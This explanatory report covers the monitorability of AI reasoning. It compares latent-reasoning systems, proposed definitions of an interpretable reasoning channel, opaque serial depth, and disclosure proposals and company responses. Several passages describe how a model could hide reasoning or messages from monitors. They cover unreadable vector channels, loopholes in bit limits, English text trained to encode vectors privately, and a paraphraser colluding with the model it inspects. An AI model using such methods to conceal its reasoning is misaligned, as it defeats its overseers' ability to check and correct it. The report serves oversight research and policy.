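RoT's accuracy collapsed without its vectors but didn't drop when it used the same 32 vectors for every problem. The vectors seem to act as a signal that it is time to answer.

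DLR's codes contained information about the problem, but changing or removing them seldom changed the answer. Wei and colleagues used a text-recognition decoder to turn the codes back into writing. The decoded text contained 53 per cent of the arithmetic steps in the reference solution to the current problem, compared with 13 per cent of those in another problem's solution. An auditor could learn something about the problem from this text, but although it would resemble an explanation, it would not show how the model reached its answer.

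These results don't show that continuous vectors are necessary and discrete codes are not, because the two systems also differ in how many vectors or codes they pass, how their developers trained them and what the training rewarded. Wei and colleagues used the released version of RoT but had to reproduce DLR themselves, and they didn't run these tests on the version of DLR trained with reinforcement learning, which scores much higher. With 300 problems, chance could easily produce differences of two or three points, but not the collapse in RoT's accuracy.

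#### A continuous channel that the model used

CALR is the counterexample. Its channel is as continuous as RoT's, but giving it vectors from another problem reduced its accuracy to almost zero, even when it also had the right question. The decoder recovered 74 per cent of the arithmetic steps from CALR's vectors, compared with 7 per cent when its output was checked against the steps of other problems. For RoT, both figures were 1 per cent.

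Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to training. In the older systems, the answering model always receives the question, so it can learn to answer without using the intermediate information. CALR adds a reader that has to produce the answer from the vectors alone. It also trains the vectors so that a fixed text-recognition decoder can recover the written solution from them. The model therefore can't improve its score by changing how the decoder interprets the vectors. This gives the vectors something like conventional meaning, because a decoder that existed before the model determines what at least part of their content means.

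Each of CALR's vectors stands for a few words of a solution but can hold far more, and the decoder might never recover the rest. CALR is also much less accurate than text, scoring 63.8 per cent on the full set of problems, compared with 81.2 per cent for the same base model trained to write out its reasoning.

An auditor also has to choose the right test of whether a model uses its vectors, because different tests can give opposite results. Wei and colleagues compared how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the vectors with how sensitive it was to small changes in the question. The ratio was highest for RoT, at 1.12, and was 0.26 for CALR. But replacing the vectors with those from another problem showed that their content mattered greatly in CALR and hardly at all in RoT.

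Wei and colleagues also tried to change an intermediate value inside CALR's vectors. Suppose one problem computes 10 and doubles it to get 20, while another computes 15 and adds 5 to get 20. If the 15 from the second problem replaces the 10 in the first, the model should answer 30, which is neither problem's answer. To make such substitutions, they replaced a block of eight vectors and let the model generate the remaining blocks. The model gave the predicted answer in 75 per cent of cases in one set of 120 problems and in 80 per cent in another. When they replaced the block only after the model had generated all its vectors, it gave the predicted answer in less than 1 per cent of cases. The later vectors therefore depended on the intermediate value.

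For this test, Wei and colleagues had to find a second problem that contained the value they wanted. With a written chain of thought, an auditor could replace the 10 with a 15.

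## How written definitions of an interpretable channel classify the stream

The rounded stream would meet a standard that required only discrete communication, although the developer would have given up almost nothing to comply. That could badly distort official measures of hidden reasoning such as opaque serial depth, which depends on which channels count as interpretable. If every discrete channel counted as interpretable, a model could pass itself a thousand unreadable vectors and its developer could still report the depth of a single forward pass.

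A usable standard therefore needs another definition of an interpretable channel. Redwood Research and Brown-Cohen et al. (Google DeepMind) have proposed several. Four channels show how these definitions differ: ordinary text, the 64 invented symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the single number with 100,000 levels, and the rounded stream. All four are discrete, but people can read only the first.

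### Limits on bits and gradients

The simplest rule would count a channel as interpretable if the model outputs only a few bits at a time. Redwood Research offers this as an option for anyone who needs an almost completely formal rule. It excludes the rounded stream, which carries 32,768 bits per step, but it counts the other two unreadable channels as interpretable, since the invented symbols carry 6 bits and the single number carries 16.6.

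Redwood Research accepts that invented symbols could be hard to monitor, but argues that a rule excluding only wide channels might still cover the designs companies are most likely to use. As developers scale up training, vector feedback may start to outperform written reasoning well before invented symbols do. Relying on this is risky, since Abstract Chain-of-Thought has already come close to matching written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens, which would save a company money.

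The rule also has a loophole. One forward pass could do a long computation and store thousands of bits in the attention cache, and the next few thousand passes could do little more than read them out. Each step would stay within the limit, but the system might work like one that had no limit. A regulator couldn't ban the cache, because ordinary models depend on it. Redwood Research suggests capping the total number of bits relative to the total computation, or capping each token's computation at some multiple of the average. Either cap might interfere with legitimate uses such as controlling a robot in real time.

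A second rule would allow a channel of any width as long as training never sent gradients back through it. Ordinary text passes because sampling blocks the gradients. Abstract Chain-of-Thought probably passes too, since its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning and treated the symbols as ordinary tokens.

Whether the single number and the rounded stream pass depends on how the developer trained the model. Both fail if the developer used the straight-through estimator. If the model instead sampled each level from probabilities it computed, as it does with tokens, and the developer trained it by reinforcement learning, the rounded stream would pass, even though it would be as wide and unreadable as before. Redwood Research considers the rule useful as part of a definition, but not as the whole definition. Developers may one day update models in ways that nobody calls backpropagation,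 and vector feedback might work well even without these gradients.

### What an auditor can get out of the channel

Other rules depend on how the finished model behaves. The question-answering test of Brown-Cohen and colleagues counts a channel as interpretable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. A more demanding stress test uses tasks that a model can do well only by writing out its reasoning, and checks whether the model can still do them while evading a monitor. Models have struggled to do this so far, which is evidence that their text is interpretable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer can in theory hide messages undetectably, and they expect that enough training for this purpose would succeed.

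A vector stream could pass the question-answering test if a probe or a translator extracted enough from it, as one probe did for reliance on hints in familiar mathematics problems. But the test covers only the questions someone chooses, so a channel that reveals whether a model used a hint may reveal nothing about a plan nobody thought to ask about. The result is also available only after training and could change with more training.

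A legibility rule would require the reasoning to keep looking like reasonably clear, grammatical language. The invented symbols, the single number and the rounded stream fail immediately. Text passes while it stays readable, but nobody can know in advance how long that will be. A company could spend heavily on training a model and find out at the end that the model no longer qualified. To avoid this, the company might train the model to make its reasoning look like clean English, which could make the text less honest or make dishonesty harder to notice.

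Redwood Research weakly opposes such a rule for these reasons, but also gives an argument for it. If text becomes garbled mostly through random drift or mild pressure, a little pressure in the opposite direction might keep it readable without making it less faithful. A stricter version of the rule would also require good reason to believe that the text faithfully represents the model's thinking. This is closer to what auditors want, but it would be much harder to judge, and Redwood Research knows of no training method that would clearly achieve it.

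#### Rewriting the reasoning

A rule of paraphrase invariance would require a model to behave and perform about the same when another system rewrites all its intermediate reasoning. Redwood Research imagines a paraphraser that removes anything without a clear meaning to people. If a 20-digit number appeared in the reasoning for no apparent reason, the paraphraser could replace it with a random one. It would have to scramble all of a channel made of invented symbols, single numbers or rounded vectors, so a model that relied on that channel would fail. However, a model would pass if it ignored its channel. Render-of-Thought may be one, since its accuracy hardly changed when it received the vectors from another problem.

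Text isn't certain to pass either. Redwood Research cites evidence that rewording can moderately reduce a model's performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt, and other evidence that models tolerate some paraphrasing after additional training. Constant paraphrasing would take a lot of computation, because each change to the text invalidates the cached activations after it. Occasional paraphrasing wouldn't prevent hidden reasoning, since a model could reason in a hidden code and then state the result in plain words that survive the rewrite. Choosing the paraphraser is also hard, because a weak model might overlook hidden content, while a model as capable as the one under inspection might collude with it.

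### Where the symbols got their meaning

The remaining approach classifies a channel by how it got its symbols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a channel to be interpretable if training directly optimized it to imitate human text or to look good to people, and if other training incentives were weak. The first condition gives the channel a natural-language prior, and the second preserves that prior. "Weak" is a matter of degree. They think current reasoning models probably still qualify, but could stop qualifying with much more reinforcement learning.

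Redwood Research has turned this idea into a rule that is easier to apply because it doesn't require deciding how much reinforcement learning is too much. Under this rule, a point in a computation is *natural-language-rooted* if it meets the following conditions.

1. Natural-language initialization. The model must first have learned to imitate material that people can understand, and what it outputs at this point must have started out as samples of such material. Code, data files, images and audio count as well as prose. So, by presumption, does the output of other models that meet the definition.
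2. No expansion of the output space. Virtually every token must have got its meaning from that initial training. The exceptions are tokens to which someone has individually given a meaning people can understand, such as a marker for the end of a text.
3. No reinterpretation as a different type of data. The developer must not redesign the model, or train it directly, so that its tokens stand for something other than the text it learned to continue. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate this condition, even if it changes how the model uses words.
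4. No gradients through the tokens. Redwood Research thinks the other conditions already imply this one, but states it separately because such gradients seem an especially likely way for a channel to become unreadable.

Ordinary text passes, but Abstract Chain-of-Thought fails the second condition because its symbols were added to the vocabulary and never occurred in human text. A developer could perhaps fix this by giving each of the 64 symbols a definite meaning and making the model keep to it, but the rounded stream has 10^9,864 possible vectors, too many for anyone to do the same.

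The single number and the rounded stream fail the first two conditions. Redwood Research discusses neither case, but its paper indicates that rounding would make no difference. The paper describes a model that draws several tokens, adds their embeddings together and uses the sum as its next input. It rejects this design even if the developer rounds the sum to the embedding of an existing token, which would give the channel the same alphabet and bandwidth as ordinary text. The token would then mean "the closest match to this combination of words" rather than "the next word".

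Before calculating depth, an analyst may also remove quantization from the model if this doesn't materially change the model's outputs. With 256 levels per coordinate, removing the rounding would probably change little, so the rounded stream would get the same depth as the raw one.

#### Text that stands for vectors

The third condition exists because a developer could satisfy the second with ordinary tokens and still pass vectors. The crudest way would be to print the rounded stream's level numbers in decimal digits. Every token would be familiar, but the text would only encode the vector.

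Redwood Research considers a more sophisticated case, in which a natural language autoencoder turns each vector into a long English description and then reconstructs the vector from it for the next step. If the descriptions were long enough to reconstruct the vectors almost perfectly, the system would compute the same thing as a model that passed vectors directly. A developer might even remove the translation to save computing time.

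The text fails the definition because training rewards preserving the vector, whether or not the text is true when read as English, so the text could become a private code. A paraphrase-invariance rule might not exclude such a code, because a code can depend on what sentences mean and so survive rewording, even if those meanings have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

An auditor therefore can't apply the definition by looking at a transcript. The same English sentence may qualify in one system and not in another, depending on how the developer trained the model and what the next step does with the text.

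#### What the definition leaves out

Text that becomes garbled during training still passes, even if nobody can follow it. Redwood Research accepts this in exchange for a rule that companies can apply before they train a model. It also expects reasoning to be easier to keep readable if models continue to have low opaque serial depth. But the first condition allows a new model to learn from the garbled reasoning of an old one, so unreadable usage could spread from model to model without any of them failing the definition. The definition also doesn't limit the amount of text per step. Redwood Research considers adding a limit, and suggests that a sentence per step would be fine but 10,000 tokens would be a concern.

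New designs also require judgement. Under Redwood Research's September 2026 definition, the assessment of a looped transformer depended on how many times it repeats its layers. The November version adds that if the repetitions share one attention cache, the depth grows with every token. Sharing a cache, a detail outsiders might never hear about, can therefore turn a moderate increase in hidden reasoning into a very large one.

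### How the four channels come out

The verdicts marked † are those of Redwood Research or Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The others are inferences from the wording of the rules.

| Rule | Ordinary text | 64 invented symbols | One number, 100,000 levels | Rounded stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | passes: finite vocabulary | passes: finite alphabet | passes: finite alphabet | passes: finite alphabet |
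| Few bits per step | passes†: 16.6 bits | passes†: 6 bits | passes: 16.6 bits | fails: 32,768 bits |
| No gradients through the channel | passes†: sampling blocks them | probably passes: trained like tokens | depends on the training | depends on the training |
| Answers an auditor's questions | mostly passes†: models struggle to evade monitors | unknown: nobody has tested a monitor | unknown: no such model | unknown: a probe or translator might help |
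| Stays legible | passes until it becomes garbled† | fails: not language | fails: not language | fails: not language |
| Survives paraphrase | uncertain†: rewording can reduce performance | fails if the model relies on the symbols | fails if the model relies on the number | fails if the model relies on the vectors |
| Natural-language-rooted | passes†, even if garbled | fails†: new symbols | fails: levels have no origin in human text | fails: vectors have no origin in human text |

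Only the definition in the last row excludes all three unreadable channels and also gives a verdict on text before training begins.

### The disagreement over soft tokens

The two groups disagree about soft tokens, which are weighted mixtures of word embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think soft tokens should count as interpretable, because they consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. In a list of six examples in roughly decreasing order of interpretability, soft tokens come fourth, between the text of reasoning models and continuous chains of thought. Redwood Research does not count them as interpretable, even when the developer only averages a few sampled tokens. A model never receives such averages while it learns to predict text, and nothing in natural language corresponds to them. Across a thousand steps, counting soft tokens as interpretable or not changes the reported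 depth by a factor of about a thousand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues disagree with Redwood Research because they judge the mixture by where it came from, while Redwood also considers what the next step does with it. The weights come from training on human text and an auditor can read them, but no convention determines how the next step should respond to the mixture. Seddik and Fard's experiments support some caution because the soft tokens they tested contributed little to the answer, though this also means those mixtures probably weren't carrying much hidden reasoning.

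Training a model to use soft tokens could change this. If a developer sent gradients through the mixtures to make them more useful, the training would add an incentive unrelated to human language. That incentive would also count against the mixtures under the second condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two groups might then agree.

The two approaches also differ over text diffusion models, which revise a whole draft at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the intermediate drafts as interpretable even if they were trained to imitate token embeddings rather than tokens. Redwood Research accepts drafts made only of tokens and rejects continuous ones. A channel can therefore qualify without being discrete under the Google DeepMind approach, and being discrete is not enough under either approach.

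### The disclosure proposal and what companies have done

Governments can ask companies what they are building before settling these disputes. On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research proposed asking companies for information without asking them to give up any design. The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that companies use only for research.

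Companies would first report the opaque serial depth of these models. Outsiders would verify the reports, and could do so without seeing the designs by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also publish evidence, perhaps every six months, about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Ideally, this would include stress tests in which a model tries to complete a forbidden side task without revealing it in its reasoning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

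A developer of the rounded stream would have to disclose it under Redwood Research's proposal, which asks companies to say whether their models communicate in latent form, store shared memories in that form, or receive parts of each other's attention caches. The proposal makes no exception for rounded vectors. The separate question about caches matters because sharing them could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth.

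As of December 2026, no company appears to have responded to the proposal by name. OpenAI had already compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, but Astral Codex Ten notes that OpenAI never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. Outsiders therefore can't convert the comparison into a number. Redwood Research recommends comparing against a model whose weights are public, which would avoid this problem.

According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, are the lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Balesni said the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI reasoning. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three argued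 that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not pursue developments that reduce it further. A company that made this commitment would still need a definition to tell which developments it covers.

OpenAI has since published some of the kind of evidence the proposal calls for. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported on two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over writing. Pachocki et al. call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing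 frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Their work includes assessing whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, which is much like applying the question-answering test to a real company's models. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading technology companies. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall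 short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
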